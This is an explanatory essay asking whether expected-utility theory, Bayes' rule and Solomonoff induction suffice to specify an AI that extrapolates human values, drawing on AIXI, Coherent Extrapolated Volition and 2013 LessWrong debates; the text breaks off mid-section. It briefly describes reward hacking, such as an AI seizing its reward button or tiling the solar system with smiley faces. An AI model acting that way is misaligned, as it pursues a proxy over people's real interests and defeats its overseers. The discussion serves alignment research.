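# Are Decision Theory, Bayesianism and Solomonoff Induction Enough to Specify an Agent That Extrapolates Human Values?

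## What are the three tools, and what is a value-extrapolating agent?

Expected-utility decision theory, Bayesian updating and Solomonoff induction are three mathematical theories about an ideal reasoner. Decision theory concerns which action an agent should take, given what it believes and values. Bayesian updating concerns how its beliefs should change as evidence comes in. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, concerns the beliefs an agent should hold before it has seen any evidence.

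Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined decision theory, Bayesianism and Solomonoff induction into one idealised agent, which he later called AIXI. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should have the goal of acting on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. An agent with this kind of goal is a value-extrapolating agent. A more ordinary design would instead have a fixed list of ends that somebody wrote down in advance. Whether the three tools are enough to specify a value-extrapolating agent, and to make it pursue its goal reliably, depends first on what each tool contains.

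### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory starts from preferences. Suppose a person can compare any two options (Completeness). Suppose also that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A (Transitivity). Then, for any finite set of options, we can assign numbers so that the options she likes better get higher numbers. This assignment is called a utility function.

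At this stage the numbers only rank the options, so averaging them makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two coin flips, one between options with utilities 2 and 4 and the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip now has the higher average.

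Decision theorists use lotteries to turn preferences into numbers that they can average. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares whether she gets the lottery or a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is at 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would work just as well as 0, 0.75 and 1. Because the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary, someone trying to serve many people at once can't tell from these numbers whether Cardiff means more to her than to her neighbour.

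The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is:

EU(action) = Σ (probability of outcome) × (utility of outcome)

The rule is to take the action for which this sum is largest. The usual argument for maximizing an average rather than, say, the worst-case outcome rests on two theorems. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two conditions to Completeness and Transitivity. Continuity requires that if a person ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, mixing each with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse the ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if she ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility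 function.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. Few real choices come with known odds, so in 1954 Leonard Savage began instead with acts whose results depend on the state of the world. For example, walking without an umbrella is comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains, and the walker isn't given the probability of rain. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among such acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a utility function for her desires (up to the choice of zero and unit) and a unique set of probabilities for her beliefs. Preferences can reveal beliefs because someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely.

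Philosophers dispute several of these axioms. Even if we grant them all, the theorems show only that a suitable utility function exists for any agent with orderly preferences. They put almost no restriction on that function's content. For example, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world can satisfy every axiom.

### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it with a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

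P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying the prior and likelihood of each competing hypothesis and adding up the results.

Exactly one of two closed boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. An agent has no reason to favour either box, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. It has a detector that beeps nine times in ten over the box with the diamond and one time in ten over the empty box. The agent holds the detector over box B, and it beeps. For the hypothesis that the diamond is in B, prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For box A, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The total is 0.5, so the agent's new probability for box B is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

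The agent now uses that 0.9 as its prior for the next piece of evidence. If an independent second reading over B produces no beep, the two products are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal, so the agent returns to 0.5.

The same arithmetic explains why a surprising prediction that comes true is such strong evidence for a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending of light by the Sun that Einstein's theory entailed. Few physicists had expected it, so P(E) was small, and dividing by a small number greatly raises the theory's probability.

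Suppose a second agent began with a probability of only 0.1 for box B. After the same beep from the same detector, it arrives at 0.5, while the first agent holds 0.9. Neither has made a mistake. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept such disagreement as a normal feature of Bayesianism and add that shared evidence should in time bring the two agents together. They also acknowledge that Bayesian updating has no rigorous general method for choosing the priors or the hypotheses to consider. It also requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered, an assumption called realizability.

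### The universal prior

Solomonoff proposed a single prior for all problems. Rathmanner and Hutter present it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the data with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. The prior includes every hypothesis that a computer could in principle simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. A hypothesis is simpler if a shorter program can simulate it.

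The set-up treats everything the agent observes as one long string of 0s and 1s, which can represent even detailed observations such as video. In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (first published in 2015), Yudkowsky (2021) has a character describe a robot with a 1920 by 1080 pixel webcam that refreshes sixty times a second. Each frame is a number of about 66 million bits, and predicting a sunrise means predicting how the string continues.

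Next, take a universal computer U, a machine that can run any program, and feed it random bits, one coin flip per bit. How probable is it that the output begins with some particular string x? The answer is the universal prior of x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

Each term is simply the chance of producing that program by flipping coins. A program of three bits turns up with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. (The sum runs over minimal programs, those from which one cannot drop bits at the end without losing x, so that no program enters it twice.)

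Shorter programs get more weight because more strings encode them. Suppose that a program of at most ten bits governs the world, and that all 1,024 ten-bit strings are equally likely. A three-bit program leaves the other seven bits free, so 128 strings encode it. A six-bit program accounts for 16 strings and a ten-bit program for one. Their shares are 1/8, 1/64 and 1/1,024, exactly the weights in the formula. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Ockham's razor, since the preference for simplicity follows from a rule that treats all strings alike. But the count depends on the choice of U, and a machine built to favour one string would make that string look simple.

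The agent predicts by comparing the weights of the possible continuations. Suppose it has seen x and, unrealistically, only two programs fit: a ten-bit program that continues with a 0 and a thirteen-bit program that continues with a 1. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives a 0 the probability 8/9. If a 1 appears, the shorter program is ruled out permanently. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with programs as the hypotheses.

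A second version of the prior assigns each computable environment ν, including those that involve chance, the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. No computer can calculate either version exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything useful and no general method exists for identifying them. M(x) can only be approximated from below, without knowing how large the remaining error is.

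### How AIXI joins the pieces

The best action depends on the losses from possible mistakes as well as on their probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a patient who has a 10 per cent chance of cancer. Missing a cancer carries a loss of 1, and needless treatment or testing carries a loss of 0.01. Acting as if the patient has cancer therefore has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. So the doctor should act as if the patient has cancer, even though that is the less likely diagnosis. If needless treatment were a serious harm, with a loss of 0.2, the expected loss from acting would rise to 0.18 and the doctor should do nothing, even though the chance of cancer would still be 10 per cent.

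In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) builds an agent called AIXI by combining sequential decision theory with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Sequential decision theory, which handles long chains of choices, solves the agent's problem if the true prior probabilities of the environment are known. Solomonoff's theory solves prediction when they are unknown, so AIXI uses it to supply the probabilities that decision theory needs.

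The agent and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, and the environment sends back an observation together with a reward, which is a number. AIXI starts with every computable environment, weighted by the universal prior, and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as the history grows. It then considers every policy it might follow, a policy being a rule that gives an action for each possible history, and picks the one with the highest expected total reward across all those environments:

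choose the policy π that maximises Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π would collect there on average. Suppose only two environments are left, one with a three-bit description and one with a six-bit description, so their weights are 8/9 and 1/9. In the simpler environment, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing, while in the more complex one, the right lever gives 5 and the left gives nothing. The expected reward is about 0.89 for pulling left and 0.56 for pulling right, so AIXI pulls left. If the right lever gave 10 instead of 5, AIXI would pull right, because a large enough reward can make up for an environment's lower weight.

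Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and he names its uncomputability as the major drawback. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the measure of intelligence behind this claim is expected total reward over all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones counting for more, and that AIXI is the upper bound of this measure by definition. The measure tracks skill at collecting reward, whatever the reward is for.

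AIXI's reward comes from outside the agent. Whatever generates the reward, whether a person with a button or a circuit in the wall, determines what AIXI works for. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as starting out highly uncertain about the reward function, but this is uncertainty about which actions will increase the reward, not about what is worth pursuing. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper warns that an AI whose target is a button that users press when the AI pleases them may go on to fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own total reward. Hutter calls his theory parameter-free, which is close to true of AIXI's beliefs, apart from the choice of U. He can leave the reward out of the parameters only because it enters as data.

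### Fred and the two boxes

The diamond example comes from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, in which a man named Fred has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who gives him box A does what he asked but leaves him with an empty box. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

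The agent with the detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being in box B. If someone has already told it what Fred would want, it assigns a utility of 1 to Fred getting the diamond and 0 to Fred getting nothing. Handing over A then has an expected utility of 0.1, and handing over B has 0.9. The tools therefore easily lead the agent to give Fred B, even though he asked for A.

The same calculation applies to the other ways to help that Yudkowsky lists. The agent could open both boxes and let Fred look. If looking is a small nuisance to him, worth 0.02 on the same scale, this option scores 0.98 and beats handing over B. But if Fred hates having his guesses checked so much that it lowers the score by more than 0.1, handing over B is better. The agent could also quietly move the diamond into box A, and the value of that option depends partly on whether Fred would mind the trick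 if he found out. Every number in these calculations except the 0.9 is a fact about Fred that the agent was given and didn't have to learn.

The box case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what code a benevolent AI should have. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would finish this process with different programs.

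Yudkowsky uses the word *dynamic* for the procedure that would start from knowledge about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, and end with his extrapolated volition. The paper describes what the dynamic should achieve but not how it would work. He admits that the label guarantees nothing, since one could also apply it to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. He offers some rough measures of how an extrapolation can go badly, and expects better ones to replace them. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man wants a banana only until he has one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today.

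Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to humankind as a whole. Yudkowsky summarizes it, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Under CEV, the AI should act where the resulting wishes converge and agree.

The clause about the people we wished we were matters most. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

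Agreement in this scheme depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we could not follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. People disagree about whether human wishes would have much in common at the end of such a process.

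### What "specify" and "reliably" demand

Specifying an agent means describing mathematically what it does in every situation it can meet. The description need not run on any machine that people could build. Yudkowsky defends this low standard in his dialogue on Solomonoff induction with an example from chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no automaton could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power, by following every line of play to its end. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 took decades of further invention, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the machine had to do.

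AIXI meets this standard. gjm, a reader of the dialogue, objected that the chess story makes Solomonoff induction look better than it is. Shannon's full search is finite, and a weaker version could run on hardware of his time. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation, and gjm estimated that a finite version would be either useless or too big for the observable universe. The objection is right that Solomonoff induction is far from practical, but the test is still usable as long as nobody mistakes passing it for being nearly finished. For a value-extrapolating agent, the test is whether someone could write the program for an imaginary computer of unlimited power. The box problem passes if Fred's utilities are given, but the dynamic, as Yudkowsky left it in 2004, fails because there is no program to run.

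"Reliably" here must mean more than consistently pursuing the same target. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code, which must keep the same target through every rewrite. He thought this was relatively straightforward, at least in theory. He was much more worried about targets that do not do what their designers think they do. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that a solar system full of tiny smiley faces would satisfy, and it would pursue that goal with perfect consistency.

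He also wrote that when spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Under his rule, if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt must fail visibly and safely. Plain expected-utility maximisation has no such rule. If the agent assigns probability 0.51 to box B and 0.49 to box A, and can only hand over one or the other, it hands over B. It will stop and ask only if asking is an option and its utility function favours it, so the caution has to come from the utility function or from an addition to the theory.

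### The missing utility function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Solomonoff induction is an attempt to specify which beliefs are reasonable, using a universal prior that ranks hypotheses about what the agent will observe. None of the three tools ranks ends in a similar way, so the utility function has to be supplied as an input.

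In the example of Fred's boxes, the agent hands him box B if its utility function assigns 1 to Fred getting the diamond, and box A if the function assigns 1 to Fred getting the box he asked for. The detector, the beep, the 0.9 and the rule for choosing are the same in both cases. A person or some further procedure has to specify which of the two functions is Fred's.

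## Are the tools a finished theory of rationality, or idealisations that keep being revised?

None of the three tools supplies a utility function, but somebody might still find a short mathematical description of a procedure that does. Steve Rayhawk gave a reason to hope for one in a comment on the online forum LessWrong, written in 2013 or earlier. (The attribution comes from a collection of quotations on the forum.) He was replying to a reader who found it unbelievable that anyone could prove a superhuman AI safe before switching it on, and who compared this to proving that a particular zygote will never grow up to be an evil dictator.

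Rayhawk answered that a simple thing can unfold into a complicated one. AIXI has a short description, but most of the hypotheses it would form about a real environment would be complex. Coq, a program that helps mathematicians construct and check proofs, has a small kernel that other proof tools have verified. Most of Coq consists of search routines, which nobody needs to verify because the kernel checks every proof they produce. If "what my designers would want" also had a small core, people could in principle check the core and let the complexity develop from it. He wanted them to prove, roughly, that the AI would recover from any disturbance about as well as if its designers had planned for it.

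### Three informal ideas that received formal cores

Rayhawk argued that such a core might exist, since people had already found cores for three other ideas that once seemed just as vague. Each core is exact only under certain assumptions, which he listed.

| Informal idea | Mathematical core | Simplifying assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Shannon information | The symbols are independent and all follow one known probability distribution |
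| Rationality | Bayesian decision theory | The agent deliberates perfectly, and its thinking has no side effects |
| Ockham's razor | Solomonoff induction | The agent has a halting oracle, and nobody questions the choice of universal computer |

Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of surprise assigns −log₂(p) bits to an event of probability p, so an event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. Suppose a source sends four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average, weighted by how often each symbol appears, is 1.75. Shannon's theory shows that no code that can be decoded unambiguously uses fewer than 1.75 bits per symbol on average, and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use exactly that many. This match is a good reason to think the formula captures something real about surprise and is more than a convenient definition.

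But if the four symbols are equally likely, the same code uses 2.25 bits per symbol, and a plain two-bit code would do better. The assumption that symbols are independent also fails for English. The letter u makes up about 3 per cent of ordinary text, which corresponds to about 5 bits of surprise, but after a q it carries almost none. The formula still works if one uses the probability of a u *given the letter before it*, and Shannon's 1948 paper treated sources of this kind. Rayhawk hoped people could do the same elsewhere, by finding a core under clean assumptions and then using it to design and judge messier versions for cases where the assumptions fail.

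Bayesian decision theory assumes perfect deliberation, meaning that the agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, without using any time or effort. It also assumes thinking without side effects, meaning that the agent's reasoning affects the world only through the action it picks. Neither assumption holds for a real helper deciding which box to give Fred. If Fred grows impatient while the helper calculates, the helper must also choose how long to calculate, and working out the best answer to that takes time as well. If Fred sees the helper hesitate and decides that the helper has no idea where the diamond is, the thinking has had an effect that the list of actions and outcomes left out.

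A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever finish. An agent with one could exclude the programs that run forever and calculate the universal prior to any desired precision.

Rayhawk picked the three cases because they were successes, but a fair test would also count the informal ideas that people have tried to formalise without agreeing on a result. Each of the three also came with a way to tell that the formula was on the right track. For surprise it was the limit on code length, and for rationality it was the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage. Nobody has yet named a comparable check for "what my designers would want", so it is harder to know when someone has found the right core.

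Rayhawk himself expected the core for this idea to be "a bit more complex". He also thought that people would need a formal account of how to make and evaluate approximations, since an approximation is more complicated than the ideal it approximates and nobody wants to verify hundreds of them one by one. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure for telling whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property. He concluded that no finite system could have universally perfect rules for approximation.

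### Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a programmer who had independently reached some of Yudkowsky's ideas in decision theory, drew the opposite lesson from two of Rayhawk's three examples. He did so in the comments on his own post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), after another participant linked to Rayhawk's comment. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and FAI stands for "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI that is safe and good for people. The endgame was a plan for a small team to build such an AI after showing that its design was safe. Carl Shulman, a MIRI researcher, expected a well-run team to adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe.

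Dai didn't see how the team could meet those standards. A design for a powerful AI rests on many philosophical assumptions, some perhaps never stated. Philosophers have made progress on many questions, but they have hardly ever agreed that an idea settles one for good. If an AI acquires great power, its designers' assumptions may nevertheless be "fixed forever as governing principles for a new reality". In his view, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction both once looked really good but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. He didn't know how the team could become confident enough in any new ideas of the same kind.

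An older episode shows what he feared. In the seventeenth century, the best available theory of gambling valued a bet by the average amount of money it pays. Consider a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The chance of ending on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ, so each possible ending adds 1 ducat to the average:

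1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A machine that maximised average money would give up any sum, however large, for a single round of the game. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value the logarithm of money rather than money itself. If we ignore the player's existing wealth, the average of log₂(prize) is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, so the game is worth the same as a guaranteed 4 ducats. People who had learned the older theory could read Bernoulli and change their minds, but the machine would have had no reason to, since by its own standard his proposal would lead to worse choices.

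Dai's reply doesn't count against Shannon's measure, which is probably the most secure of the three precedents. But that measure also addresses the easiest problem, since Shannon asked how many bits a message needs and left aside what the message means and whether anyone should care about it.

### Short answers and how to check them

Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that hard philosophical problems are hard because people are confused about them, and that once the confusion clears, the true answer should fit on a page or less. He contrasted them with predicting the shape of a protein, which is hard because there is a great deal of real detail to get right.

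Dai answered with the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The answer is a single bit, yes or no, yet the problem is still extremely hard. He doubted that a page would be enough if "the answer" includes everything needed to show that it is correct. Mathematicians can at least recognise a proof of P ≠ NP, but he thought people can only gain confidence in a philosophical answer slowly, by trying and failing to find holes in it or a better alternative.

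The history of the tools supports Dai on this point. The universal prior fits on one line, so its length never made its faults hard to find. Yet according to Dai, Yudkowsky himself once thought it harmless for an AI to use this prior, even though it assumes that the universe is computable. A short answer has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed, but it can still rest on an unstated assumption that nobody has thought to question.

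Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which past attempts are good evidence of how future ones will go. Yudkowsky had written that when people attempt many similar problems and tend to be too optimistic, the overall success rate is a better guide than the details of one's own plan. Dai applied this rule to Yudkowsky's own project and asked whether philosophy wasn't such a case. Yudkowsky replied that philosophers who cannot agree on free will seemed to him like "entirely different sorts of creatures". He named only Gary Drescher, who had solved the problem of free will in the same way he had, as comparable to himself. He said he would be nervous if Drescher had also spent decades failing at a problem Yudkowsky planned to work on.

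Dai then asked about the people who invented Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, all of whom had missed the problems that others found later. He was afraid that Yudkowsky would get an answer wrong while believing it was right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. He said he had already found Yudkowsky overconfident about metaethics, utilitarianism and personal identity. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also took part, doubted that people must settle such questions before building advanced AI.

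### How bad is philosophy's record?

One participant in the 2013 discussion objected that Dai's history suffered from a selection effect, because people stop calling a problem philosophy once they solve it, which leaves only the unsolved problems under that name. Galileo, Descartes and Newton thought of themselves as working in the philosophical tradition, but today we class much of what they found as physics and mathematics.

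Another participant quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had considered this objection. In 2009 the PhilPapers Survey asked around 1,000 professional philosophers about thirty important questions. With the undecided left out, the answers typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers granted that today's big questions might be big because they are still open, as in physics, where experts disagree about string theory. As a better test, he imagined asking the philosophers of 1611, 1711, 1811, 1911 and 2011 what the big questions are and how they would answer them, along with the big questions from earlier rounds, and then doing the same with mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He predicted that philosophers would have converged much less than the others. Nobody has the data, so this remains a prediction. It also isn't obvious how to run the survey, since a philosopher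 of 1711 might have listed questions that now belong to biology.

Dai accepted that some problems leave philosophy when people solve them, but he noticed that these are mostly problems whose solutions are straightforward to verify, by checking a proof or running an experiment. The problems in designing a safe AI did not look like that to him. His critic replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. If the brain had been only a conduit for the soul, for example, cognitive science would be even harder than it is.

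The three tools fit both accounts because only part of their subject has moved from philosophy into mathematics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem that anyone with the training can check, but philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person *must* satisfy its four conditions. Someone who builds an agent to maximise expected utility needs both the theorem and an answer to that philosophical question, but can prove only the theorem.

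### Could an agent built on the tools find their faults?

Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) starts from the same history but treats it as a success. People began with no concept of probability, then developed the ideas of average winnings, subjective probability, Bayesian updating, expected utility and the universal prior, and later came to suspect that even these were wrong or incomplete. Foragers and farmers did not need to do this kind of work to survive and reproduce, so Dai found it surprising that humans can do it at all.

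He thought that an agent built from the three tools could not. If it used the universal prior, it would never realise that the prior was wrong, or that Bayesian updating is the wrong thing to do in some situations. A variation on Fred's boxes shows how an agent can get stuck. Suppose the agent is certain that the diamond is in box A or box B, but Fred has put it in his pocket. The detector is silent nine times in ten over an empty box and one time in ten over the box with the diamond. The agent takes one reading over each box and hears nothing. The two silences cancel out, so the agent still assigns each box a probability of 0.5. A hundred more silent pairs would not change this, although a person would have begun to wonder long before then whether the diamond was in either box.

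If the pocket instead has a prior of 0.01 and each box 0.495, three pairs of silent readings raise the pocket's probability to about 0.88. Each pair has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the diamond is in the pocket and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if it is in one of the boxes, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of the pocket by 9. With a prior of zero, the pocket's probability would still be zero, because zero times anything is zero.

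The universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so it would not leave out Fred's pocket. But it gives zero weight to a world that no program could simulate, and evidence cannot raise that zero, just as it could not raise the zero for the pocket. An agent that can rewrite its own code has the same problem. It will change its prior if it expects the change to help, but it uses its current prior to judge what will help.

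In another exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky suggested having an AI choose between decision algorithms, so that people would not have to find the best one by hand. He compared this to Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote a search through possible moves and did not need to repeat the centuries in which human players built up their skill. If the chosen algorithm chose itself when asked to choose again, that might be a sign that nothing deeper was left to find. Another participant pointed out that Deep Blue's designers had relied on a great deal of advice from grandmasters, including a library of opening moves.

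Dai objected that infinitely many algorithms would choose themselves, and that some of them contain mistakes. An agent with the universal prior might well be one of these, since it would judge every rival by that prior. He wrote that human philosophy is prone to error but can also tolerate and correct its errors in a way that no proposed decision algorithm can. Such an algorithm, if given the wrong prior or utility function, will simply keep using it.

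Dai's argument assumes that the tools are wrong, which later sections examine. It also doesn't explain what humans are doing when they notice such faults. Dai listed three possibilities: most kinds of mind can do philosophy and utility maximisers are a strange exception, evolution produced the ability as a side effect of something else, or humans were simply lucky. He had no way to tell which was right. Until we know, it is hard to say what a designer would have to add to the tools to give an AI the same ability.

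### Laws and tools of thought

Will Newsome, another contributor to LessWrong, doubted that Bayesian theory belongs at the foundation. He wrote that nobody knew whether an AI that approximates AIXI would be intelligent, and asked how anyone could then be confident that AIXI defines intelligence. He thought newer work in decision theory showed that Bayesian structure applies only in certain cases, and he wasn't sure that "prior" is a meaningful basic concept. Asked which research he meant, he cited earlier posts on the forum, including one by Dai. A wider prior might be enough if the universal prior's only problem is that it leaves some worlds out, but the correct theory may not contain a prior at all if Newsome is right.

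He offered little argument for this claim himself, so it is only as strong as the work he cited. But his question about AIXI is a good one, because AIXI ranks first only under one particular way of averaging reward across environments. Someone who doubts that this is the right average has no reason to accept the ranking.

Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) contains what is probably the best defence of an ideal that no one can compute. Yudkowsky distinguishes tools, which people pick up when they suit the job, from laws, which are true whether or not anyone can use them. In an ordinary flat maze, for example, the straight path from A to C is never longer than a path through B, even for a walker who doesn't know the maze or has good reason to take the longer way. By this definition, Bayesian updating and expected utility are laws, though this report usually calls them tools.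 So Solomonoff induction can still be an ideal even though nobody can run it, much as geometry remains true even though it won't lead anyone out of the maze.

Shannon's limit works as a law in this way. The limit for the four-symbol source is 1.75 bits per symbol, so an engineer whose compression program uses 1.9 knows that she can save at most another 0.15. The theorem doesn't show her how to write the program, but she can use it to decide when to stop improving it. If the four symbols are in fact equally likely, however, the true limit is 2 bits, and no program can reach 1.75. The defence therefore works only for someone who has the right law. It answers the complaint that the universal prior is impractical, but not Dai's objection that the prior may be wrong or Newsome's doubt that the law has a prior in it.

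Dai has not changed his mind since. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of AI safety problems that he had spent years trying to make clear to others. It still includes probability theory, decision theory and Solomonoff induction, along with CEV, "provable" safety and UDT, the decision theory he proposed himself. The list is only headings and links, so it shows what he considers unsolved but adds no new argument. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, the post that led to the list, he had argued that making obscure problems clear is more important than working on them directly, because a solution to a problem that few people understand is unlikely to reach the AI systems that companies deploy. He now sees one source of hope in future AI advisers that might understand these problems better than today's decision-makers do. Those advisers would have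 to be good at philosophy, which brings him back to the question from 2010.

### Three separate charges

Critics object that nobody can compute the tools, that their assumptions are false of real agents, and that they don't specify what to value. People often don't distinguish these three objections, so an answer to one can look like an answer to all of them.

The objection about uncomputability applies mainly to Solomonoff induction and to AIXI, which depends on it. Bayes' rule and expected utility are easy to calculate when the hypotheses and options are few, as they were with Fred's boxes. Yudkowsky's distinction between laws and tools and his example of Shannon and chess are both good replies to this objection.

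Giving the agent a halting oracle would not make the assumptions true. The agent would still think inside the world, so Fred could still watch it hesitate. The oracle would also create a new problem, because no ordinary program could simulate a world that contains one. The universal prior would therefore give the agent's actual world no weight, and the agent would be certain that it lived in a different one. Rayhawk already concedes in his list of assumptions that real agents will not satisfy them. He expected people to repair each core as Shannon did when he allowed letters to depend on each other, but Dai doubts that anyone could know when the last repair had been made.

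Suppose somebody has made all the repairs. The agent has perfect beliefs about Fred and can predict that he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. It can also predict that after thirty years of study he would ask for neither box and would be embarrassed that he ever wanted a diamond. Both predictions are correct, but the agent's beliefs don't determine which one it should act on. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, similarly places world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty under the design of reliable agents, and covers the specification of values in a separate part.

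Rayhawk hoped a fourth core would fill this last gap. Dai thought it might be harder to fill than the others, because mistakes about rationality seem to be mistakes for any mind, while morality may be only a huge computation particular to human minds. If so, human values could not fit on a page of mathematics, and a short core could at most describe how to infer them from people.

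## Does Solomonoff induction settle what the agent should believe?

A procedure for inferring what people value must start from accurate beliefs about those people and their world. Solomonoff induction has unusually strong proofs of predictive accuracy. If a program could simulate the world, an agent using Solomonoff induction will in the long run predict its observations almost as well as if it had known that program from the beginning. But these proofs cover only what the agent goes on to observe. To choose well, it also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and there are few guarantees about that.

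### What the proofs guarantee

The universal prior's prediction is an average over all computable hypotheses, in which each hypothesis μ has the weight 2^(−K(μ)). No term is negative, so the average is at least as large as any one of its terms:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

Here M(x) is the probability the agent gives to the observations x, and μ(x) is the probability μ gives them. Mathematicians call this property dominance. If the true hypothesis takes ten bits to describe, the agent gives whatever actually happens at least 1/1,024 of the probability that someone who knew the truth would have given it. By Shannon's measure, the agent's total surprise over its life is at most ten bits more than that person's.

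A limit on surprise also limits mistakes. Suppose a 1,000-bit program determines every bit the agent sees. Someone who knew the program would never be surprised, so the agent's total surprise cannot exceed 1,000 bits. Each time the agent gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it adds at least one bit to that total. It can therefore make at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long it runs.

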